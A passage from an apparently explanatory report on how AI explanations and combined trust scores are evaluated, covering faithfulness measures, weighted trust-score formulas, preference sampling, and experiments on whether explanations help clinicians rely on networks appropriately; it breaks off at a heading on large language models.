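They also proved a result about partial dependence, a method that plots the model's average output at each value of a feature. When the features are independent of one another, adding up these curves gives the best possible summary of the model as a sum of separate effects. Any remaining error comes from features acting together, so a developer can tell a poor explanation from a model that no sum of separate effects could describe well. But features in real data are rarely independent. On the real datasets, 48% of the results for the other methods were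 better than those for partial dependence.

The measure's main weakness is that an explanation scores no higher for describing how features act together, which is the issue the credit-denial example leaves open. The measure also averages many attributions into one curve, so errors about individual applicants can cancel out. Finally, it doesn't account for whether a person could follow the explanation, so one spread over forty features could score well and be useless to a loan officer.

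Even this measure depends on its settings. When each curve could be stretched or shrunk to fit the model, LIME's score rose from 54% to 76%, while SHAP's rose only from 80% to 82%. LIME had captured much of the pattern but understated its size, which matters only if the reader needs the size of an effect and not just its direction.

### Is a single standard a reasonable aim?

Shanklin and colleagues would give up the search for one measure. Whoever evaluates an explanation would instead state the comparisons, the rule for a favourable response and the aggregation, and justify them for that particular use. The best objection is that this gives the organisation being assessed a great deal of freedom. A lender could probably write a respectable justification for whichever measure made its explanations look best, and a regulator would have to review each lender's justification separately. Shanklin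 and colleagues themselves cite warnings that companies can use the ambiguity of explanations to select ones that are hard to contest.

A single standard would make such selection harder. It would also let buyers compare results from different vendors, which is why, according to Dembinsky and colleagues, researchers often call for one. Even an imperfect measure would often be better than current practice. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers that introduced explanation methods, in which one in three relied on anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing-looking examples.

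The argument against a single standard is that people need explanations for different purposes. A rejected applicant wants to know which changes would help, while an official looking for discrimination wants to know whether race or sex played any part, even a small one. A measure that gives the first kind of explanation a high score could give the second a low one, and an average of separate scores for each purpose would be hard to interpret for either.

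On this evidence, a single measure of explainability for every use is not a reasonable aim. Classifier performance has no single measure either. A hospital chooses among the share of sick patients a model finds, the share of its alarms that are right, and the AUC, depending on the decision it has to make. But each of these has a fixed definition, so two vendors who report the same measure have calculated the same thing. Explanation measures could also have fixed definitions and settings.

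Measures could also be required to pass a common test before they are used. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes one for language models. The researchers edit a model so that they know which of two explanations is faithful, then count how often a measure scores that explanation higher. Suppose a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it identifies her as a singer. An explanation that cites the number of albums she has sold should get a lower score than one that cites her occupation. Selbæk and Hammer's test with damaged explanations works on the same principle, and the infidelity measure failed part of it.

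Such a test can eliminate bad measures, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness could both pass and still rank two reasonable explanations differently. Someone then has to choose among the remaining measures. For credit denials, a regulator could do this once for all lenders by specifying the reference profile and how to rank factors that act together.

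## Can all the measurements be combined into one trust score?

Even if a regulator settled how to measure explanations of credit denials, a bank would still have to make one decision about the model from separate results for accuracy, robustness and fairness. To help, several teams have calculated combined trust scores, which, unlike NetTrustScore, put measurements of several properties into one number.

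### The Zurich algorithm

In 2023, Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues, in *A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models*, published an algorithm developed mainly at the University of Zurich. It works on models that use tabular data. The user uploads the model, its training and test data, and a factsheet on how the developers built it. The algorithm then takes up to 23 measurements, grouped under four properties:

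- Fairness has seven. Four compare outcomes between groups of people, and the others check how well the model fits its training data, how much worse it does on test data, and whether the classes are of similar size.
- Explainability has four: the type of model, its size, the share of features that are highly correlated, and the share that hardly matter to the output.
- Robustness has seven, most of which estimate how small a change to the input can alter the output.
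- Accountability has five, which cover how the developers prepared the data and trained the model, and whether the factsheet is complete.

The measurements come in different units, so the algorithm uses preset thresholds to convert each one to a score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). It then averages twice, first within each property and then across the four:

$$T=\sum_p w_p\sum_{m\in p}w_m\,s_m$$

Here *s* is the score for measurement *m*, the inner weights set how much each measurement counts within property *p*, and the outer weights set how much each property counts. The four properties count equally by default, but users can change all the weights and thresholds.

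Huertas Celdran and colleagues tried the algorithm on two programs that detect cyberattacks on small computers used as radio sensors. Both programs use support vector classification, the same older technique as the newsgroup classifier, so the published comparison doesn't involve a neural network.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Fairness | 2.8 | 2.7 |
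| Explainability | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Robustness | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Accountability | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Trust score | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The first classifier's four scores average 3.1, and the second's average 2.5. The team concluded that the first was more trustworthy, although the second was more accurate. No weighting of the four properties would put the second ahead, because the first scores at least as high on each. The second's lead in accuracy was two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, since it had only 391 test samples and the first had 888.

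### What went into the two scores

Just over half of the gap between the trust scores comes from accountability. The researchers trained both classifiers on the same dataset but prepared it differently. They split the data 80/20 between training and testing for the first classifier, which scores 5, and 90/10 for the second, which scores 2. They also put the features on a common scale before training the first, which scores 4, but not the second, which scores 1. If the five accountability measurements count equally, these two differences explain the whole 1.2-point gap in accountability.

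Compared with the commonly recommended 80/20 split, a 90/10 split gives a classifier more training data and leaves less for estimating its accuracy. This doesn't make the classifier worse at detecting attacks, but with equal weights, the choice of split alone changes the final trust score by 0.15 points.

The fairness scores of 2.8 and 2.7 are not comparable, because they average different sets of measurements. The first classifier's score covers the fit to the training data, the drop on test data and the balance of the classes. The second's also includes two comparisons between groups. The algorithm makes such comparisons only if the user chooses to name a protected group. A bank that named none would get a fairness score for its loan model without any comparison between men and women.

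The algorithm calculates the explainability score without producing or checking an explanation. For these classifiers, the score depends on the type of model, its size and the number of correlated features. Two neural networks of the same size, trained on the same data, could get the same score even if LIME described one accurately and the other badly.

Other combined scores leave even more to the user. *ComplAI* (2022) describes an "AI Trust factor", a weighted sum of scores for explainability, robustness, fairness, performance and how well the model handles changing data. The user chooses the weights and which scores to include, so a vendor could leave out its model's worst score.

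### A trust score for explanations in Madagascar

An error in one component can be hard to spot in a combined score. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (August 2026), Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues proposed a trust score for explanations. They tested it on 253 records about food security in Madagascar, each with 83 features such as rainfall and rice production. They predicted the level of malnutrition with a neural network and two models that combine many decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost. They used SHAP and LIME to explain the predictions.

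The score is *T* = α*R* + β*F*, with both weights set to 0.5 by default. *R* measures how little the explanation changes when the researchers add noise to the input. *F* is supposed to measure faithfulness by removing features, like the deletion measures described earlier. The researchers replace the *k* features that the explanation ranks highest with their average values and calculate

$$F_k=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|+\varepsilon}$$

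where *f(x)* is the model's original output, the other *f* is its output without those features, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They repeat this for 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 features and average the results.

Suppose the model's output is 0.8. *F* is 0.25 if removing the "important" features lowers the output to 0.2, and 1 if removing them changes nothing. The formula therefore gives its best score to an explanation that names features the model ignores. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes a value near 1 as meaning that removing the top features "noticeably shifts the prediction".

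The published results fit the formula better than the text. For LIME's explanations of the neural network, *F* is 0.984 with three features removed and 0.734 with 82 removed. According to the formula, removing three features changed the output by less than 2% on average, and removing nearly all of them changed it by about 27%, as expected. According to the text, removing three features had a bigger effect than removing 82. Ralinirina and colleagues nevertheless interpret the 0.984 as a sign that LIME's top three features are important to the network. Removing SHAP's top three changed the output by 16%, so those features seem to be more important.

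Replacing *F* with 1 − *F* makes the score match the text. The last column of the table shows the score recalculated this way from the published averages. These recalculated values do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Explanation method | Stability (*R*) | Average *F* | Published trust score | Trust score with 1 − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SHAP | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.55 |
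| Random forest | LIME | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.756 | 0.44 |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 0.658 | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.52 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.729 | 0.47 |
| Neural network | LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 | 0.43 |

The correction reverses the order of LIME and SHAP on the neural network. LIME led by 0.81 to 0.73 before the correction and trails by 0.43 to 0.47 after it. SHAP stays ahead on the other two models because its explanations of them were much more stable. The model with the highest score changes from the random forest to XGBoost.

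The correction also undermines one of the paper's conclusions. The team trained a second version of each model with regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Regularisation raised the published trust score for all six pairs of model and explanation method. When the score is calculated with 1 − *F*, regularisation lowers it for three pairs and hardly changes it for the other three.

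XGBoost's high stability with SHAP may also be misleading. For some cases SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero, so the researchers added a tiny constant to each value to make the calculation possible. If the noisy copies of a case also get all zeros, the explanation looks perfectly stable, so an explanation with no information can raise the trust score.

The paper reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.805 to 0.816 for LIME on the neural network. This narrow interval reflects only how much the score varies with the choice of test cases. A reader needs the separate results for each number of removed features, which the paper publishes, to see that part of the formula moves the score in the wrong direction.

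### Asking the people affected to set the scales

Every combined score depends on somebody's judgement of how much each property matters. Multi-criteria decision analysis is a set of methods for collecting these judgements systematically and using them to choose between options with different strengths. Confiance.ai, a French government-backed programme of companies and research institutes, adopted it for safety-critical systems. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can strictly "measure" trustworthiness, because measuring means comparing a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind, and trustworthiness has no standard unit. They want instead to estimate how well a system satisfies its stakeholders.

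Their method has four steps. The assessors first arrange the properties in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the top and specific properties such as accuracy at the ends of the branches. They then choose a measurement for each specific property. Third, they convert every result to a scale from 0 (the property is absent) to 1 (fully satisfactory). Mattioli and colleagues recommend a technique called MACBETH for this, which builds the scale from people's judgements of how much better one level of performance is than another. For a network that detects pneumonia, doctors might say that raising the share of cases found from 80% to 90% matters far more than raising it from 50% to 60%, because they would not use the network at either 50% or 60%.

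The last step combines the results. A weighted sum treats each property as if its value did not depend on the others, which Mattioli and colleagues consider a major limitation. They suggest the Choquet integral, which also gives weights to combinations of properties. With two properties, where *a* is the higher score and *b* the lower, it comes to

$$C=b+\mu\,(a-b)$$

where μ is the weight of the stronger property on its own. Suppose one network scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for robustness, and another scores 0.5 for both. With μ = 0.5, the formula is an ordinary average and both networks get 0.5. With μ = 0.2, the lopsided network gets 0.26 and the balanced one still gets 0.5. With μ = 0, only the weaker property counts.

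The assessors can therefore decide how far a strength may make up for a weakness. But the number of weights grows quickly, because each combination of properties needs its own. Four properties need 14 weights, and the Zurich algorithm's 23 measurements would need more than eight million if an assessor combined them all at once. The tree reduces this number because the assessors combine only a few properties at each branch.

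The aggregation step was still unfinished in 2023, and the paper doesn't give a combined score for any real system. In *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI*, Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) switched to tropical algebra, a kind of arithmetic that replaces addition with taking the larger or smaller of two numbers. Taking the smaller prevents a high score from cancelling out a low one.

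Some researchers hope to reduce the role of judgement. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) applies PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, but somebody first has to decide how a system's components and the trustworthiness requirements depend on one another.

### Trying thousands of weights

Even people who know the subject well often find it hard to state exact weights. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require them. A program draws thousands of sets of weights at random. For each set, it calculates every model's weighted sum and records which model comes first. A model's trustworthiness score is the share of sets in which it comes first.

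Users can still express a rough preference by giving each property a number. The program uses these numbers to draw random weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution. With the numbers 1, 1 and 1, the weights vary widely and favour no property. With 5, 3 and 3, the first property gets about 45% of the weight on average, and the weights vary less between draws.

Steinle tested the method on published evaluations of language models, though it would work equally well for X-ray networks. One evaluation, TrustLLM, covers 21 models and six properties. With no preference between properties, GPT-4 won 44.8% of the draws. When the number for privacy rose from 1 to 2, Llama-2 led with 44.0%, and at 10 it won 99.3%. A buyer can use such results to see whether the choice of model depends on a preference they are unsure about.

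The usual alternative that needs no weights is to discard a model only if another model scores better on every measurement. This rarely leaves a single model. In a second evaluation, DecodingTrust, it eliminated one of eight models.

The share of draws a model wins is a poor measure of whether it is good enough to use, though. If a hospital considers only one network, that network wins every draw and scores 100%, however bad it is. If a vendor releases a new version that is slightly better at everything, the old version's score falls to zero although nothing about it has changed. Consistent runners-up also do badly. In TrustLLM, Ernie came second of 21 models when Steinle averaged the results, but scored 0.0% with preference sampling. Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalise such models and that scores depend on which rivals are in the comparison.

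### Should strength in one property make up for weakness in another?

Each random draw in preference sampling still produces a weighted sum, so a high score for one property can offset a low score for another, as in the Zurich algorithm. With that algorithm's default weights, a loan model that scored 1 for fairness and 5 for the other three properties would get 4.0 and rank above a model that scored 3.9 for all four.

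The DecodingTrust results show how much the rule for combining scores can matter. The table covers the three models with the highest averages, all from 2023. The first and last columns of figures are calculated from the published scores (out of 100) for the eight properties.

| Model | Plain average | Average with 60% of the weight on robustness | Weakest property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | **74.7** | 69.7 | 40.6 |
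| GPT-3.5 | 72.5 | 71.8 | **47.0** |
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | **71.9** | 41.0 |

Each of the three models comes first under one of the rules. Llama-2 has the best average because its extremely high scores on fairness, privacy and avoiding stereotypes make up for its low score on machine ethics. GPT-3.5's lowest score is higher than the lowest score of either other model.

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) suggests allowing some offsetting, so that a temporary decline in one property is tolerated while the others remain high. Developers update systems after release, and the systems' measurements go up and down. If every small drop led to a new official assessment, companies and regulators would waste a great deal of effort. Ferrario compares this approach with roadworthiness certificates and star ratings for cars, which condense many safety checks into one judgement.

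The comparison with roadworthiness is a better argument for minimum standards than for a combined score, because an inspector should reject a car with failed brakes even if its lights are excellent.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take this view of safety. They measure the reliability of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as managing a database. Their overall score averages three properties: consistency, robustness and predictability. They calculate safety separately as

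$$\text{safety}=1-P(\text{violation})\times E(\text{severity}\mid\text{violation})$$

where a violation means breaking a rule such as "delete nothing without permission", and severity runs up to 1. They leave safety out of the average and treat it as a hard constraint, because an average would hide rare disasters.

An agent that does catastrophic harm in one task out of 100 has a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. If it scores 0.90 on each of the other three properties, adding safety to the average would raise its overall score from 0.90 to 0.92. Ferrario cites this work as an example of a composite assessment, but he would include safety in the composite.

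Ferrario's proposal could still include a hard limit, because he would divide the possible combinations of measurements into a few levels, such as high, medium and low trustworthiness, rather than take a weighted average. Small changes within a level would have no effect, but a drop to a lower level would be a reason to reassess the system. A regulator could set the boundaries so that any system below a minimum for safety was in the lowest level, whatever its accuracy. Ferrario suggests that a program could learn the boundaries from data, but people would first have to sort examples into levels, so the boundaries would still depend on human judgement.

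Letting a high score on one property offset a low score on another is easiest to defend when both properties affect the same people in a similar way. A hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy on clear scans in return for much better accuracy on blurred ones, if the change meant fewer missed cases overall. Offsetting is much harder to defend when some people gain and others lose. If a bank's model wrongly refuses loans to some women, its high robustness score does not help them.

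### When a single number is worth having

The best argument for a combined score is that a hospital deciding whether to buy a network has to weigh the properties against one another anyway. If it compares a dozen separate results informally, nobody can check how it reached its decision. A formula makes the weights explicit, so others can challenge them. Ferrario would require developers to declare and justify their weights in a standard format so that regulators could compare them. A single number is also convenient for monitoring a system over time, if the formula and weights stay the same.

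This argument supports publishing the weights and the separate results along with the total, but it doesn't show that a high total means a system is trustworthy. Huertas Celdran and colleagues did not check whether the classifier with the higher trust score later detected attacks more reliably, and Ralinirina and colleagues did not test whether people made better decisions with higher-scoring explanations. A convincing test would score many models before release and then record how often each failed in use.

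For now, a buyer could set a minimum for every property that matters and use a combined score only to rank the models that pass. Setting the minimums still takes judgement. If the minimum were 40 for every property in DecodingTrust, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would all pass, and Llama-2 would have the highest average. If it were 45, only GPT-3.5 would pass. But a hospital can justify a minimum by the harm it is meant to prevent, for example by stating how many missed cases it is willing to accept, which is easier than explaining why fairness should count for exactly a quarter of a trust score.

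## Do explanations help people rely on a network when they should?

A doctor usually sees a network's output and then makes the final diagnosis, so a hospital that wants to limit missed cases has to consider how doctors use the output as well as how accurate it is. Researchers use the term *appropriate reliance* for accepting a system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. One of the main arguments for explanations is that they help people avoid both.

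Reliance is a behaviour, so a questionnaire about trust measures it poorly. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway.

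### Agreement is not the same as reliance

Counting how often people agree with a network's errors can also overstate how much they over-rely on it. In a trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of these cases, and in 93 of them (77.5%) the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong output. The pathologist's diagnosis without the model was also wrong in 81 of those 93 cases, so only 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong.

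The pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one in 12 of the 120 cases. That rate understates the problem, because they could only do this when their own diagnosis was right. The published counts imply that it was right in at most 39 cases, so they adopted the model's error in at least 31% of the cases they had diagnosed correctly.

To separate influence from coincidence, most experiments ask for a decision before the participant sees the output and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, of which 20 used this design. About half reported two shares that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for them, which amount to

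$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switched to the correct output}}{\text{person wrong at first, network right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{kept the correct decision}}{\text{person right at first, network wrong}}$$

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays and gets 75 right, while the network gets 85 right. Both are right on 65, only the radiologist on 10, only the network on 20, and neither on 5. After seeing the network's outputs, the radiologist switches to the correct answer in 15 of the 20 cases, a relative AI reliance of 0.75, and keeps the correct answer in 6 of the 10, a relative self-reliance of 0.6. The radiologist ends with 86 right. A colleague who accepts every output has a relative AI reliance of 1, a relative self-reliance of 0, and 85 right. Final accuracy hardly distinguishes the two doctors, although one never catches the network's mistakes. A doctor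 who always knew which answer to choose would get 95 right.

These experiments may underestimate over-reliance in hospitals, because participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the network's output. That probably made them think harder than a busy doctor who sees the output straight away.

### The trust coefficient

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a single number for whether people lean too far towards a model. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

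$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The trust coefficient divides the information that people's decisions share with the model's outputs by the information they share with the true labels:

$$T=\frac{I(\text{human decisions};\text{model outputs})}{I(\text{human decisions};\text{true labels})}$$

Schmidt and Biessmann interpret a coefficient above 1 as too much trust in the model and a coefficient below 1 as reliance on one's own judgement. They also divide both quantities by the average response time. The same time is in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out, and the coefficient does not reflect how long people take, although Schmidt and Biessmann write that it does.

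They tested the coefficient by paying online workers to classify 1,024 film reviews as positive or negative. The workers saw either plain text or text with three words highlighted to explain the output of a logistic regression, which was right 87% of the time. LIME chose the words in one condition, and in another a simpler method called COVAR chose words that tend to appear when the model gives a particular output.

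| Highlighted words | Workers' accuracy | Trust coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.713 |
| Chosen by LIME | 81.7% | 0.961 |
| Chosen by COVAR | 84.5% | 1.215 |

Workers who saw the words COVAR highlighted made the fewest mistakes, but Schmidt and Biessmann concluded that these workers overtrusted the model. None of the workers saw the model's outputs, so they had nothing to accept or reject. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) makes a similar objection, that Schmidt and Biessmann's coefficient measures agreement rather than reliance.

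The coefficient also depends heavily on the model's accuracy. With two equally common classes and errors spread evenly between them, someone who blindly copied a model that was right 87% of the time would score about 2.3. If the model were right 99% of the time, they would score about 1.1, which looks almost ideal. A hospital would learn more from the two shares above, because they show which kind of mistake its doctors are making.

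### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation, which Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes as follows:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with experts on a real task, such as radiologists diagnosing patients.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses a simplified task that lay people can do, such as judging explanations of animal photographs.
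- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people and relies on formulas such as the deletion curve.

Most evaluations of explanations are functionally grounded, meaning they don't test the explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback". It found such phrases in 253 papers, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

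The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", one of the most common names for such a test. Suh and colleagues point out that even ten times as many would be only 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences involved users. Both figures mean that most researchers in the field do not check whether their explanations help anyone.

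Few studies test explanations with experts. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of networks that recognise standard views in fetal ultrasound. Sixty-three offered explanations and 22 measured how faithful the explanations were, but only four reported evidence from users that explanations improved clinicians' decisions or helped them judge when to trust the network.

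Many of the tests that do involve people are weak. Suh and colleagues found papers that only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, and others that relied on two or three experts. Satisfaction is an especially poor measure. Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) that most explanations satisfy users more than no explanation does, even when they are wrong. Stefanowski describes a more careful survey, in which 148 people chose the best explanations of animal photographs without knowing which method had produced them. The survey measured which explanations people prefer, but not whether they would notice when the classifier was wrong.

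### Clinicians and a biased model

One of the largest experiments with clinicians tested what happens when a model is systematically wrong. Jabbour and colleagues published it in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

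Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and explanations than without AI. With predictions from a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points. It still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians also saw explanations, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), even though explanations should have been most useful here because they gave clinicians a chance to notice the bias. A hospital would be taking a serious risk if it expected its doctors to catch a biased model by reading its explanations.

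### Small gains from explanations in medicine

Explanations did better in a study of skin cancer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images with only a network's prediction, and later diagnosed the same images with both the prediction and an explanation. The explanation marked a region of the image and used dermatologists' own terms to name the feature that pointed to the diagnosis.

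The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of moles they identified correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain was statistically significant but small (Cohen's *d* = 0.29, where 0.2 is conventionally "small"), amounting to less than half an extra correct answer per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

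No group saw the images twice without explanations, so some of the gain may have come from the second viewing. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes memory a less likely cause, but the dermatologists could still have improved through practice with the task. The dermatologists also agreed with the network slightly more often when they saw explanations (87.4% of cases versus 85.5%). Following a fairly accurate network more often can raise a doctor's accuracy even if the doctor is no better at spotting the network's mistakes.

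Other studies of clinicians suggest that most of the benefit comes from seeing the network's prediction rather than an explanation of it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Without help, they were right 82.5% of the time. Their accuracy was 87.7% with the network's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the difference the heatmap made was not statistically significant.

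Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ran a similar three-stage test with ten sonographers, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. According to *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), the sonographers felt more confident when they saw explanations, but their trust in the model and reliance on it did not change significantly. Some performed worse. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on reliance. But greater confidence without better decisions is a problem in a hospital, because a confident doctor has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

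Reviews also show mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

### When explanations make wrong outputs more convincing

In some experiments, explanations made people follow the system more whether or not it was right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote to be more or less persuasive. The explanations increased participants' reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve. Participants also took longer to decide, which matters in an emergency department.

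In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding a written explanation to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no measurable increase in over-reliance. But the effect of explanations on following correct advice did not differ significantly from their effect on following incorrect advice. If the advice is usually correct, following it more often is enough to raise appropriate reliance, so these gains are weak evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

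Warnings about uncertainty do not reliably prevent over-reliance either. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using a network that displayed an uncertainty score. They still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explanations of the uncertainty made the experts more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones that the network had marked as uncertain. The researchers report no such improvement for the most dangerous errors, wrong predictions with low uncertainty. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is plausible because explaining a low uncertainty score gives little reason to doubt the prediction.

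Results from online workers may not apply to specialists. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin conditions, in which explanations made lay people more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on whether it contains something the person didn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. Explanations improved people's decisions when they had to spot deceptive texts, which is hard to do unaided. They helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because the highlighted words added almost nothing people couldn't see for themselves. The paper suggests running a pilot without explanations to find out what information people are missing, then choosing explanations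 that supply it.

Changing how people work may help more than changing the explanation. Raees and Papangelis report positive results for second opinions and for *cognitive forcing*, which means designing software so that people must think before accepting an output, for example by recording their own answer first. In the experiments they cite, explanations that highlighted features or showed similar examples had no clear effect on appropriate reliance. Cognitive forcing takes time, though, so a hospital might reserve it for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

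### Do higher-scoring explanations help people more?

Developers who improve an explanation's score on an automated measure usually assume that users will benefit, but very few studies have tested this. The most direct test, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), was an experiment that varied only the correctness of the explanations.

The researchers generated wavy curves and hid a small peak in those of class A and a small dip in those of class B. Random movements in the rest of the curve were about as large, so the peak or dip was hard to find unaided. A heatmap highlighted part of each curve as the reason for a simulated AI's decision. For some participants the highlight covered exactly the right stretch, and for others the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was right. Each of the 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback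 and then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more, where guessing would be correct about half the time.

| Share of the highlighted stretch that was right | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Participants did much better with perfect heatmaps than with heatmaps that were 70% correct. But raising correctness from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A developer could therefore raise an explanation's correctness score considerably without helping users. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants performed close to chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe what the AI was looking for. Participants' own ratings of the explanations indicated how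 well they had done only when the heatmaps were perfect.

The experiment isolates the correctness of explanations well because the researchers knew the right explanation and the participants had no background knowledge to rely on. But it doesn't validate any particular formula for use on a real network, where nobody knows the right explanation. The participants were also lay people, and they predicted the AI's decisions rather than deciding whether to accept them.

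Studies with real explanation methods have mostly found weak links between automated scores and usefulness. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin and colleagues showed people heatmaps and asked them to predict the outputs of classifiers, including one that told huskies from wolves by the background. According to Baer and colleagues, that study found no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's predictions, and on some datasets people predicted worse with the more faithful explanations. Methods that differ in faithfulness also differ in how complicated their heatmaps look, so these comparisons cannot show that faithfulness itself was unhelpful.

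People's opinions of explanations do not closely follow the automated scores either. *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2024) found only limited correlation between users' ratings of heatmaps and the insertion and deletion measures. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) examined explanations that describe what would have to change to get a different output, such as a higher income for a rejected loan applicant. It found that automated measures aligned only weakly with people's ratings, and that combining several measures did not reliably help. A mismatch with ratings is less worrying than a mismatch with performance, because a wrong explanation can easily satisfy people.

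A stronger test would check both whether an explanation reflects how the network made its prediction and whether that same explanation helps clinicians. *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey, proposes such a test for medical networks that explain a prediction by comparing parts of a scan with learned examples, called prototypes. Researchers would remove the highlighted region to check whether the match with the prototype depends on it, then remove the prototype to check whether the prediction depends on the prototype. They would also ask experts whether the prototype makes clinical sense, and measure whether clinicians decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone. The survey found no study that had done both removal tests, let alone all four checks.

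## Do these tools work on large language models?

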